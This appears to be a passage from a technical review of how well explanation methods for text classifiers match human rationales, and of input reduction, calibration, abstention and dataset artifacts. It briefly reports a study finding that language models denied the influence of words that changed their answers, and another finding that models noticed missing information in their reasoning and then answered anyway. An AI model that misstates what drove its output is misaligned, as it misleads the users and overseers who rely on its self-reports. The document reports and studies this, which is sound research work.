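| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

The three methods got their best results on CoS-E, but two of them did worse there than random scores (last column), and the third barely beat them. On FEVER, attention and gradients also fell below random. Part of the reason may be that FEVER's rationales are whole sentences. A method that finds the two decisive words of a sentence gets no further credit unless it also ranks the sentence's other words highly.

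DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention agrees best with people, but in this table it leads on only three of the five datasets. Its most impressive results are on the two datasets with the longest documents, clinical trials and BoolQ, where it scored 0.506 and 0.525, compared with 0.014 and 0.074 for the random baseline. These figures may be an artefact of the calculation. If every word has the same score, the precision-recall curve has only two points, and the area under a straight line between them is (1 + share of words marked) / 2. Using the random baseline's results to estimate that share gives 0.507 and 0.537, close to attention's results. Attention weights spread over thousands of words could easily be so small that most of them tie.

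Atanasova and colleagues compared more methods, on three kinds of model. These are the average precisions for BERT:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, size only | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Gradient times input, averaged with signs | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |
| Masking one word at a time | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
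| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |

The methods in the first two rows start from the same numbers, one for each dimension of a word's embedding. Taking the overall size of those numbers gives the best agreement on all three datasets, while averaging them gives some of the worst. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words.

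Input reduction uses essentially the same score as the averaged version, since Feng's estimate sums the same products instead of averaging them, which doesn't change the ranking. On e-SNLI, the averaged version matched human rationales only slightly better than random scores did. If the same was true of Feng's models, input reduction was already discarding words that people consider important at the first deletion.

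Masking one word at a time is a form of leave-one-out, so the third row is relevant to Feng's statement that leave-one-out words closely match human perception. The words it highlighted matched human judgement fairly well on sentence pairs and tweets but hardly at all on film reviews. Redundancy in long reviews would explain the poor match there.

Atanasova and colleagues also scored untrained networks with random weights. The untrained BERT models agreed with people no better than random scores did, so BERT's agreement in the table depends on training. But on film reviews, the size of the LSTM's gradient scored 0.108 after training and 0.106 before, compared with 0.079 for random scores. On e-SNLI the figures were 0.502, 0.410 and 0.297, so more than half of the agreement above chance was there before training. One possible reason is that an LSTM's gradients tend to be largest near the end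 of a text, where a reviewer may sum up and where the hypothesis may come in an entailment pair.

### Rationales and current models

Researchers can also ask a current language model directly which words mattered. Brandl and Eberle have since revised their paper to cover Gemma3 (12 billion parameters), Llama3.1 (8 billion), Qwen3 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). In the sentiment and forced-labour tasks, each model classified a text and, if the classification was correct, listed the words that supported it. For the climate claims, each model evaluated the evidence and then the claim.

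The models' choices agreed moderately with people's on English film-review sentences, with most kappas between 0.4 and 0.6. In news articles that might report forced labour, agreement depended on the type of evidence. For "excessive overtime" it ranged from 0.21 to 0.48, and for "abuse of vulnerability" from 0.12 to 0.17. Words such as "hours" reveal overtime, but readers usually have to infer vulnerability. On the climate claims, Gemma3 reached 0.24 and the other three models scored between 0.12 and 0.18. These scores are low, but the annotators themselves reached only 0.36.

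These are words a model names, not attribution scores. A model can name plausible words without identifying what determined its answer, because it was trained on a great deal of text in which people justify their opinions. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen and Gemma models often denied the influence of words whose deletion changed their output. Gemma3 also had the highest overall agreement with people but the lowest average F1 of the four models at detecting forced labour.

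Brandl and Eberle applied gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation to the same models, and the results were much less like human rationales. The highest scores often went to the marker that opens the text, which Tan and colleagues had excluded from their heatmaps. In the news articles, high-scoring tokens included "Reuters", "CNN" and parts of web addresses. Among the 5 percent of tokens from each source with the most effect on the answer, common function words made up 34 to 39 percent for human rationales, 35 to 38 percent for the tokens the models named, and 12 to 25 percent for attribution methods. People mark phrases like "She told me", while attribution methods highlight isolated words.

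A researcher who wants agreement with people can also train for it. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, fitted a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words annotators would mark from BERT's attention weights. BERT itself didn't change. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time, tested it on a third, and compared it with 13 existing methods:

| Test data | Best existing method, F1 | ExpNet, F1 |
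|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.350 | 0.398 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.356 | 0.468 |
| Hateful and offensive posts | 0.396 | 0.473 |

Existing methods had to highlight a fixed number of words per text, set to the average length of a rationale, while ExpNet could vary the number from text to text. This may explain part of its lead.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training rationales for the film reviews and the ungrammatical sentences, after Mihaila had refined the prompt on 30 human-annotated examples per dataset. Two people independently annotated each of those test sets, so the scores do measure agreement with people. But the version of ExpNet tested on hateful posts was trained only on the other two tasks, so it learned what counts as evidence entirely from Claude's rationales.

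### From agreement to quality

Mihaila argues that in fields where human understanding matters most, such as medicine and law, agreement with human rationales is a more principled test than word deletion. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a judge who acts on a convincing but false explanation is a reason to think the opposite.

A program can partly match human highlights without ever running the classifier. Suppose it shades every noun and adjective in a review. In "the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy", it would shade "year", "best", "unpredictable" and "comedy". If an annotator marked "best", "most" and "unpredictable", the program would score an F1 of 0.57, the same as the method in the worked example. Its score would be the same even if the classifier relied only on "the". Random scores are too weak a baseline to expose such a program. A better baseline would choose at random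 among the content words, so that methods get no credit for merely avoiding function words like "and".

Words can be good evidence for a label without having much effect on a particular model. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, trained simple linear classifiers to find the words that best predicted a news article's topic. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.75 percent when Patil deleted the top supporting words from each article and 85.37 percent when random words were deleted instead. Readers would probably accept the supporting words as reasons for the topic, but DeepSeek-R1 classified most articles correctly without them, perhaps because the rest of the article made the topic clear.

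Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because a faithful method won't highlight a word people need if the model doesn't rely on it, as with "Broncos" in Feng's example. Atanasova and colleagues found that methods with high agreement were not necessarily the most faithful, and that the most faithful methods did not necessarily have high agreement. Agreement is more informative when the method stays fixed and the model changes. For BERT on e-SNLI, the same gradient method's agreement score rose from 0.254 before training to 0.624 after, which suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the words people use as evidence.

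### People who read the highlights

*The Explanation Game* (2020) tested whether people could guess the label from the selected words alone, which overlap with a rationale doesn't show. Two annotators guessed the labels of 200 film reviews and 200 SNLI pairs. For each review, they saw only the selected words, shuffled and displayed as a cloud. For each SNLI pair, they saw the premise this way and the hypothesis in full. They were about as accurate with words chosen by erasure, which scores words by removing them, as with words chosen by attention or by human annotators. Attention worked better than gradients.

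This provides some of the evidence missing from Feng's study and supports the claim that leave-one-out selects meaningful words. But the task was easier than Feng's, because a few words can be enough to judge a film review and the SNLI readers saw the whole hypothesis.

A highlight is meant to explain the model, but a reader who finds the correct label may still be unable to predict the model's output. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Dong Nguyen (2018) asked crowd workers to guess a classifier's output, including when it was wrong. In one review, the writer calls Steve Martin "one of the funniest men alive" but complains that none of this shows in the film. The classifier labelled the review positive, and highlights on "funniest" and "hilarious" would help a worker predict that mistake.

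The workers saw the full text with the top 10 or 20 words highlighted by leave-one-out, by gradients, by one of two versions of LIME, or at random. The texts were film reviews and newsgroup posts about either Christianity or atheism, and the classifier was a small neural network. Five workers judged each text in each condition. For the newsgroup posts, 406 workers made 7,200 judgements, which implies 144 posts. The classifier was 93.9 percent accurate on 717 test posts, so it mislabelled about 44. If all of those were among the 144 posts, a worker who ignored the highlights and always gave the correct label would have matched the classifier about 69 percent of the time, so the comparison with random highlights is essential.

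Nguyen found a moderate correlation between how well workers predicted the classifier's output from the highlighted words and how much deleting those words affected the classifier. A method that finds influential words therefore tends to help people predict the output, but other factors also affected the workers' judgements.

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) ran three evaluations with people on convolutional networks. They tested whether explanations reveal how a model behaves, justify its predictions, and help someone investigate a prediction the model is unsure about. The methods had different strengths, so a ranking for one purpose may not hold for another.

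All of these uses depend on people reading the shading correctly. In 2022, Schuff and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge how important the words in a heatmap had been to the model. Their answers depended partly on the words' length and position, even though the shading already showed importance. Two words with the same score can therefore seem unequally important, so even a faithful heatmap can mislead readers.

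A search of recent papers found no repeat of these highlighting experiments with people and language models from 2025 or 2026.

### A language model as the reader

The most similar recent study, Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), uses a language model in place of the crowd workers. GPT-5-mini predicted how Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini the passage, the first question and the target model's answer to it. GPT-5-mini then predicted that model's answer to the second question, including whether the target model would decline because the passage had no answer. Hong and Roth measured how much more often the prediction was exactly right when they also gave GPT-5-mini an explanation of the first answer.

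| Explanation of the first answer | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Highest-scoring evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reason the model gave after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The figures are gains in percentage points. Knowing the most important word did not help, and listing the top three words instead of one brought only a small improvement. This is a harsh test of word importance, since a heatmap shades every word in its context and GPT-5-mini saw only a short list. It is also more demanding than Nguyen's test, in which workers predicted the output that the highlights explained. GPT-5-mini had to predict the answer to a different question.

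A chain of thought helps predict a model's answers partly because it contains information about the passage. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini Llama's chain of thought and asked it to predict the other two models' answers. The average gain was 18.2 points, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama itself, so most of the benefit was not specific to Llama. In one case, the chain of thought stated that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which any careful reader could have noticed. GPT-5-mini then correctly changed its prediction from a founding date to no answer.

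Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the target models, with and without explanations. Only chains of thought consistently improved the imitation. Sentences did not, so they may be useful only to a reader like GPT-5-mini that can see the explanation. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor for Llama, the chain of thought was again the most helpful explanation, and the sentence was the most helpful of those based on attribution scores. Hong and Roth leave open how closely either predictor resembles a person. A person might learn more from a single highlighted word than GPT-5-mini did, or misread it in the ways Schuff and colleagues describe.

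## Overconfidence as a cause, and training against it

Feng's SQuAD model was more confident in its answer when given only the word "did" than when given the full question. Feng and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to how such models learn, and they tried to correct it by training models to have low confidence on input fragments. Later experiments confirm that this training leaves longer fragments but cast doubt on whether overconfidence is the whole explanation.

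### Rubbish examples

Standard training minimises the loss −log f(y | x), summed over texts x with correct labels y. Every x is a complete question or sentence, so the loss doesn't depend on the model's output on fragments. It would be the same whether the model answered the one-word question "did" with confidence 0.35 or 0.95. On complete texts, the loss keeps falling as confidence in the correct label approaches 1, so training keeps pushing that confidence up.

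Goodfellow and colleagues had found a similar fault in image classifiers, which sometimes label pure noise with high confidence. They called an input a rubbish example if a model confidently assigns it a class even though a person can easily see that it belongs to none. Feng and colleagues put reduced inputs in the same category. Unlike noise, which looks nothing like a photograph, a reduced input may be only one deletion away from a sensible question, as when "Broncos" was removed from the Super Bowl question.

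Overfitting is one possible source of the excess confidence. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that, late in training, networks can lower their loss by becoming more certain without becoming more accurate. If this caused the strange fragments, input reduction should leave more sensible ones when applied to a model from early in training. Feng and colleagues ran it on copies of the SQuAD model saved after every pass through the training data, and the early copies gave similar results. This is good evidence against overfitting as the cause. Overconfidence could still be the cause, because the early copies had never learned to be unsure about fragments either.

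### Rewarding uncertainty on fragments

The remedy uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels:

H(f) = −Σ f(y | x) × log f(y | x)

With three labels, entropy ranges from 0, when one label has all the probability, to 1.10, when each has a third. The SNLI model gave "dancing" a confidence of 0.706. If the other two labels shared the rest equally, the entropy was 0.81.

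Feng and colleagues reduced every training example and kept all the shortest versions that the beam search found. They then continued training the finished models to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ × Σ H(f(y | x̃))

where the first sum covers the ordinary examples x and the second covers the reduced examples x̃. The weight λ was small, at 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for visual question answering.

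Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. It went from 77.41 to 78.03 on SQuAD, from 85.71 to 85.72 on SNLI, and from 61.61 to 61.54 on visual question answering. The average reduced input grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI, and from 2.30 to 2.87 on visual question answering. Feng and colleagues then repeated both crowd experiments with the new fragments:

| Task | Human accuracy, before | After | Preferred to random words, before | After |
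|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 31.72 | 51.61 | 53.70 | 62.75 |
| Visual question answering | 40.60 | 51.85 | 61.60 | 61.88 |
| SNLI, entailment | 27.66 | 32.37 | 42.31 | 50.62 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 60.60 | 63.90 | 49.87 | 56.92 |
| SNLI, neutral | 52.66 | 50.50 | 50.64 | 58.94 |

The improvement is clearest on SQuAD, where people recovered about two-fifths of the performance they had lost when the questions were first cut down. After this training, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence in its answer was 0.52 instead of 0.91. The SNLI hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" shrank to "two man dancing", which a reader could reasonably say contradicts a premise about a man and a woman.

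Longer fragments would help people even if the extra words were random, so the accuracy figures can't show that the models now keep better words. The preference test is fairer because it compared each reduced version with a random one of the same length. Preference for the reduced version rose by nine points on SQuAD but did not change in visual question answering, so the higher human accuracy in visual question answering may come from length alone.

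As a control, Feng and colleagues trained models to have low confidence on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths as those produced by input reduction. This neither raised accuracy nor made the reduced inputs longer. A likely reason is that input reduction searches many fragments for one that still produces the original answer, and it can find the few on which a model remains confident even if confidence is low on most random fragments.

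It is also possible that the fine-tuned models learned only to assign low confidence to short questions. Input reduction would then stop sooner, even if the models still ignored "Broncos" in the full question. Comparing leave-one-out scores on full questions before and after the extra training would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Well-calibrated models, short claims

If overconfidence causes the meaningless fragments, models with accurate confidence should leave more meaningful ones. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi tested this with RoBERTa on three fact-verification datasets: FEVER, VitaminC (FEVER evidence edited so that the correct labels flip) and CovidFact (claims about COVID-19).

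They measured calibration by expected calibration error, or ECE. The calculation sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.90 to 0.95. For each bin B, it takes the gap between the share of correct predictions and the average confidence, then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |accuracy in B − average confidence in B|

Suppose a model makes 80 predictions with confidence 0.95 and gets 72 right, and makes 20 with confidence 0.60 and gets 14 right. It is overconfident by 0.05 in the first bin and underconfident by 0.10 in the second. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6 percent.

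Kruengkrai and Yamagishi compared plain training with three ways of discouraging certainty. A confidence penalty rewards entropy, label smoothing replaces the fully certain training label with a slightly less certain one, and a combined penalty does both. They applied each either to ordinary claims or, following Feng, to reduced claims. Each cell gives the ECE in percent, then the average number of tokens left by input reduction:

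| Training | CovidFact | FEVER | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.2; 5.8 | 2.4; 4.1 | 4.0; 2.4 |
| Label smoothing, ordinary claims | 9.8; 5.2 | 1.8; 3.7 | 1.9; 2.4 |
| Confidence penalty, ordinary claims | 7.3; 4.7 | 1.5; 3.7 | 2.6; 2.3 |
| Combined, ordinary claims | 6.6; 5.2 | 2.0; 3.5 | 1.7; 2.3 |
| Label smoothing, reduced claims | 7.4; 6.1 | 1.9; 6.5 | 4.2; 3.9 |
| Confidence penalty, reduced claims | 13.5; 6.2 | 2.1; 6.8 | 4.1; 4.2 |
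| Combined, reduced claims | 10.6; 7.2 | 2.1; 7.0 | 4.1; 4.3 |

The models with standard training were already well calibrated on FEVER and VitaminC. They were slightly underconfident in the bin above 0.95, which held most of their predictions. Reduction still shortened their claims to about four tokens on FEVER and two on VitaminC. Better calibration on ordinary claims never made the reduced claims longer, and usually made them a little shorter.

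CovidFact is a weaker test because plain training left the model badly calibrated there. It still provides a clear example, the false claim "Raspberry pi about to avoid ventilators for coronavirus victims". The company was increasing production to help ventilator manufacturers, so the word "avoid" makes the claim false. The model classified the claim as false with confidence 0.999, and its confidence was still 0.989 when only "ators for av irus" was left.

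Applying the penalties to reduced claims lengthened the fragments on all three datasets. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi describe worse calibration as the trade-off, which is true relative to applying the same penalties to ordinary claims, except for label smoothing on CovidFact. Compared with plain training, however, calibration improved on CovidFact and FEVER and was nearly the same on VitaminC. The trade-off is therefore mostly a smaller improvement in calibration, because a penalty that applies only to fragments does less to correct confidence on full claims.

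Longer fragments weren't necessarily more meaningful. CovidFact's false claims were made by changing one decisive word, such as "lower" to "higher", so a program can check whether that word remains after a claim is reduced. After plain training, it remained in 49.5 percent of the correctly classified claims. Feng's method, the confidence penalty on reduced claims, raised this to 60.1 percent. Label smoothing on reduced claims lowered it to 44.7 percent, and the combined penalty lowered it to 36.5 percent, even though it left the longest claims. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi didn't test the fragments on people, so this check is their only direct evidence about meaning.

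### Confidence on full claims and on fragments

Calibration is an average over a particular set of inputs. An ECE of 2.4 percent on full claims places no limit on the model's confidence in a fragment, because the calculation includes no fragments. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi also ran their plainly trained models on shortened claims, scoring the answers against each original claim's correct label. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE:

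| Input | CovidFact | FEVER | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full claims | 82.7; 15.2 | 96.2; 2.4 | 94.2; 4.0 |
| Reduced claims | 82.7; 10.5 | 96.2; 6.3 | 94.1; 8.4 |
| Random tokens, same length as reduced claims | 56.9; 34.5 | 64.3; 27.8 | 62.4; 23.4 |

The last row shows that good calibration on full claims can disappear on fragments. The calibration error there is very probably overconfidence. CovidFact has two labels, so confidence can't fall below 50 percent, and an accuracy of 56.9 percent leaves little room for underconfidence.

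The middle row is misleading because ECE treats the original label as the right answer to the fragment, whereas Feng and colleagues think the fragment has no right answer and the model should be unsure. Input reduction preserves the model's answers, so accuracy stays almost the same while confidence usually falls. On FEVER the model may therefore count as underconfident about fragments that a reader can't judge.

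These results weaken the claim that general overconfidence produces the strange fragments. They don't refute the narrower claim that training never teaches a model to recognize when a text is too incomplete to judge, since a model can lack that ability and still be well calibrated on complete texts.

Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, changes a model's confidence without changing its predictions. It divides all the model's logits by one number τ, chosen on held-out data. Suppose a classifier with two labels favours one of them by 4 logits on a full claim and by 3 on a fragment. Its confidences are 0.98 and 0.95. With τ = 2, they become 0.88 and 0.82, but the model chooses the same label both times, so a fragment that preserved the prediction before scaling still preserves it afterwards. Feng and colleagues make the related objection that temperature scaling fits confidence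 to accuracy over the whole distribution and can't correct particular inputs.

### Costs on other datasets

Pretrained models such as BERT tend to be better calibrated than older networks, including on unfamiliar data, so Longpre and colleagues expected the reduced questions from these models to make more sense. But BERT's reduced questions averaged only 1.2 to 2.3 tokens across six question-answering datasets. In 85 percent of SQuAD cases, BERT was more confident with the reduced question than with the original.

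That percentage is partly a result of the search, which favours deletions that keep confidence high. But the search can't explain why such fragments exist. If 40 percent of BERT's reduced questions were empty, the share reported for SQuAD, then BERT was more confident with no question than with the real one in at least a quarter of all cases.

They trained BERT with a version of Feng's entropy reward, mixing equal numbers of ordinary and reduced questions from the start of question-answering training. Human F1 on the new reduced questions rose from 41.6 to 60.7, and exactly correct answers rose from 32.0 to 43.5 percent. It is unclear how much of this gain came from better words, because the new questions were longer and the human test had no random questions of the same length.

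Longpre and colleagues then measured the effect on questions from other sources, which Feng's study had not done. They trained models on six datasets and tested them on twelve. F1 fell by an average of 0.2 points on the dataset used for training and by 2.7 points on the others, with a 95 percent margin of error of 1.1. Models trained on SearchQA lost the most, 5.9 points. Those trained on SQuAD lost 1.5, with a margin of 2.3, so there may have been no loss. On a version of SQuAD designed to mislead models, the SQuAD-trained model improved by 3.1 points, although the average over all six models fell by 0.6.

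Removing confident answers to fragments should not have hurt performance if those answers were only a fault. The 2.7-point loss may mean that the penalty suppressed signals that help on other datasets, or that any training for uncertainty on short questions would do similar damage. Training models with the same penalty on random fragments would have been a useful comparison.

### Incomplete questions and current models

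A search of recent papers found no study of the confidence of 2025 or 2026 language models on questions shortened by input reduction. Several papers instead examine abstention, in which a model declines to answer, expresses doubt or asks for the missing information.

The shortened questions in these studies usually remain grammatical. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, then combined these with other unanswerable questions in a benchmark of 20 datasets. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the versions without it. The main comparison used models such as GPT-4o and o1, which are now old.

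*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models still abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 percent of questions with missing premises. The models often noted the missing information in their chains of thought and then answered anyway. Gu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired responses, to encourage abstention on such questions. A Qwen3 reasoning model's abstention rate rose from 21.1 to 63.6 percent, but its chains of thought identified missing information in 77.8 percent of cases, so some of its remaining failures occurred even though it had detected the gap. When Gu and colleagues trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, the models abstained almost every time they had detected missing information.

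In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with 83 human participants on questions with and without enough information to answer. All the models were worse than the participants at recognising when to abstain, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. But the participants had an easier format, because they saw examples of both kinds of question and chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". Training the models with a reward for stopping once their reasoning had settled whether information was missing improved abstention by 14.7 percent on average, and the models kept their ability to answer complete questions.

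For some models, filling gaps with unsupported claims is largely a default that users can change with an instruction alone. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 received reference material that covered only part of each question. It made unsupported claims on 71 percent of the parts that the material left out. Adding one sentence that told it to stay within the material reduced this to zero. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 90 to 6 percent, but the model then withheld answers to 7 percent of the parts that the material did cover.

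*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest equivalent to reducing a question to "did". It replaced the task description with "xxxx" for models that carry out tasks step by step in simulated environments. The models could still see their earlier actions and the current situation, and the prompt allowed them to ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took an action anyway in 81.3 percent of responses in a simulated household, 36.7 percent in a science environment and 94.6 percent in an online shop.

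In the household, it acted in 99.7 percent of responses when the situation suggested an obvious next step, and in 28.9 percent when a choice remained open. The surrounding context may prompt an action much as Feng's Tesla passage could suggest an answer whatever the question was. However, acting is less clearly a mistake than answering "did", because some actions in a simulation are harmless whatever the task.

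Liu and colleagues offer a training explanation close to Feng's. A model can often predict the next action in a recorded demonstration from the context alone, so likelihood training doesn't force it to use the task description. Their remedy compares the loss on the same response under the correct task and under a similar but different one, and penalises the model if the contrast becomes weaker than it was before training. For Qwen3-8B, average success in unfamiliar settings was 47.6 percent with this penalty and 42.5 percent with ordinary training. Longpre's penalty lowered performance on unfamiliar datasets, but the systems are too different for a direct comparison. Liu's penalty encourages a model to use the task description, while an entropy reward only teaches it to be unsure when most of the question is missing.

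## What short inputs reveal about the features models use

Overconfidence can explain why a model's confidence is high when it sees only a fragment, but not why it gives a particular answer. When the question about Tesla shrank to "did", the model still picked "Colorado Springs experiments" out of the passage. The remaining word may have carried a dataset artifact, a pattern that predicts the answer only because of how people made the dataset, or a real clue that people overlook. Or it may have contributed nothing, because the model would have chosen the same answer from the passage alone. The explanation may differ between examples.

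### Clues left by crowd workers

To build the SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a premise taken from an image caption and asked for three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspected that workers had relied on a few quick tricks, so they trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which would be right 34.3 percent of the time. Using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, the classifier was right 67.0 percent of the time.

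To find the clues, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

This score is zero if a word is no more common with a label than with the others, and positive if it is more common. "Nobody" and "no" scored high for contradiction, because denying something is an easy way to contradict it. So did "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many captions describe dogs. Entailed hypotheses tended to contain general words like "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral ones often added a reason, such as a woman selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their example of an entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors."

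Some of Feng's one-word hypotheses could have kept their labels because of such clues. "Nobody" makes no sense as a hypothesis, but it predicts contradiction well. However, none of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction appeared in more than 3.2 percent of the contradictory hypotheses, so the classifier must have combined many clues.

Hypothesis length is another clue to the label, but input reduction destroys it. About half of the hypotheses with five tokens or fewer were entailments, while half of those with at least twelve were neutral. Length would therefore suggest, if anything, that a one-word hypothesis is an entailment, but the model labeled "dancing" a contradiction. Feng and colleagues knew about the artifacts in SNLI but attributed their results mainly to poor estimates of uncertainty.

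Gururangan and colleagues also tested three models that saw both sentences. They were right on 92 to 93 percent of the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and on 69 to 73 percent of the rest. The researchers conclude that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap suggests they did, but pairs without telltale words may be harder for other reasons, and 69 percent is still about twice what guessing would achieve.

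Anyone who trains on SNLI still has to deal with these clues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main words a hypothesis-only model learned to associate with contradiction. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on entailment data written by language models, including GPT-4. Classifiers trained on one model's data worked much better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share writing patterns of their own. Neither study tests whether a current language model uses such clues when it labels a pair of sentences.

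### Short claims and default labels

If artifacts explain the short fragments, claims with different labels might shrink by different amounts. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi compared average claim lengths, in tokens, before and after reduction:

| Dataset | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CovidFact | 19.7 → 11.9 | 20.5 → 3.1 | (no such label) |
| FEVER | 10.4 → 4.9 | 10.9 → 4.9 | 11.4 → 1.9 |
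| VitaminC | 10.7 → 2.6 | 10.7 → 1.9 | (no such label) |

They conclude that supported claims have to stay longer to keep their label. They suggest this is because people who build such datasets usually make refuted claims by altering true ones, which leaves artifacts. CovidFact fits this account well, but FEVER doesn't, because its supported and refuted claims both shrink to 4.9 tokens.

The artifact account has a harder time explaining VitaminC. Its evidence is edited so that the same claim should appear once as supported and once as refuted, so the wording of a claim should reveal little about its label. Yet these claims shrank to only about two tokens, so the model must have relied on something other than their wording.

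The model may have a default label that it gives whenever a claim contains too little information. For FEVER's third label, this would be sensible, because a claim cut to two tokens doesn't contain enough information to judge, and a careful reader would choose the same label. In CovidFact, the default may be "refuted", which would explain why "is associated" was enough to keep a false claim refuted, and why true claims needed almost twelve tokens to overcome the default.

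Artifacts would produce the same pattern in CovidFact, so the lengths alone can't show what caused it. Giving the model the evidence with a blank claim would help, but Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's procedure never does this because it always leaves at least one token.

### Answers from the passage alone

A question-answering model has no fixed set of labels, but a passage can still suggest a default answer. Longpre and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, finding that 40 percent of reduced SQuAD questions were empty.

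However, the 40 percent is hard to reconcile with their other results. They also tested BERT on questions shortened at random to the same lengths. If 40 percent of the reduced questions were empty, the same 40 percent of the random ones should have been empty too, and BERT would have answered those as it answered the originals. Its F1 on the originals was 87.74, so the empty questions alone should have given it about 35 on the random set, but it scored 26.42. The count of empty questions may come from a different set, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the true share is uncertain.

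BERT scored 26.42 on randomly shortened questions, almost the same as the 26.5 that people scored. On the words that input reduction kept, it scored 87.74, the same as on the original questions, because reduction preserves its answers. If the passage usually determined its answer, BERT would have scored nearly as well on random words. For most questions, then, BERT's answer depends on which words are left.

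Context can also be enough for a current model to act on. GPT-5.6-Sol kept acting in Liu's simulated household without a task description, but that doesn't show that it ignores the description when it has one.

### The same fragments from different models

If the words left by reduction were accidents of one model's training, another model would keep different words. Longpre and colleagues trained ten models on SQuAD with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. They then measured the overlap between the reduced questions by generalised Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens two questions share by the number in their union, counting repeats. For example, "what name" and "name cinema" share one of three tokens, or 33 percent.

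They repeated the comparison with different kinds of model and with BERT models trained on different datasets:

| What differs between the models | Overlap, percent | Overlap with random deletions, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 57.1 | 13.8 |
| DrQA and BERT | 32.1 | about 13 |
| BERT and XLNet | 29.8 | about 13 |
| Training dataset, tested on SQuAD | 35.0 | 12.8 |
| Training dataset, tested on NewsQA | 36.1 | 18.7 |
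| Training dataset, tested on SearchQA | 16.0 | 11.6 |

The models trained with different seeds left exactly the same fragment 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for two random deletions. This is good evidence that the fragments aren't due to chance. The overlap was lower between different architectures and datasets, but still mostly well above the random level.

Two models may also leave different words that would work for either of them. Longpre and colleagues therefore tested whether a model trained on one dataset could answer questions that a model trained on another had reduced. For example, the SQuAD model reduced SQuAD questions, and a model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, answered them. Its F1 was 78.16 on the original questions, 61.32 on the reduced ones, and 22.78 on random fragments of the same length. The share of the gap that the reduced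 questions closed is

(F1 on reduced − F1 on random) / (F1 on original − F1 on random)

which is 38.54 / 55.38, or 70 percent. The average over all 30 pairings of six datasets was 46.6 percent, and individual pairings ranged from 23 to 81 percent.

On SQuAD questions, models trained on other datasets closed between 46 and 70 percent of the gap, while people who read BERT's reduced questions closed only 23 percent of theirs. The reduced questions therefore helped other models much more than they helped people, as one would expect if the questions contained a signal that people overlook.

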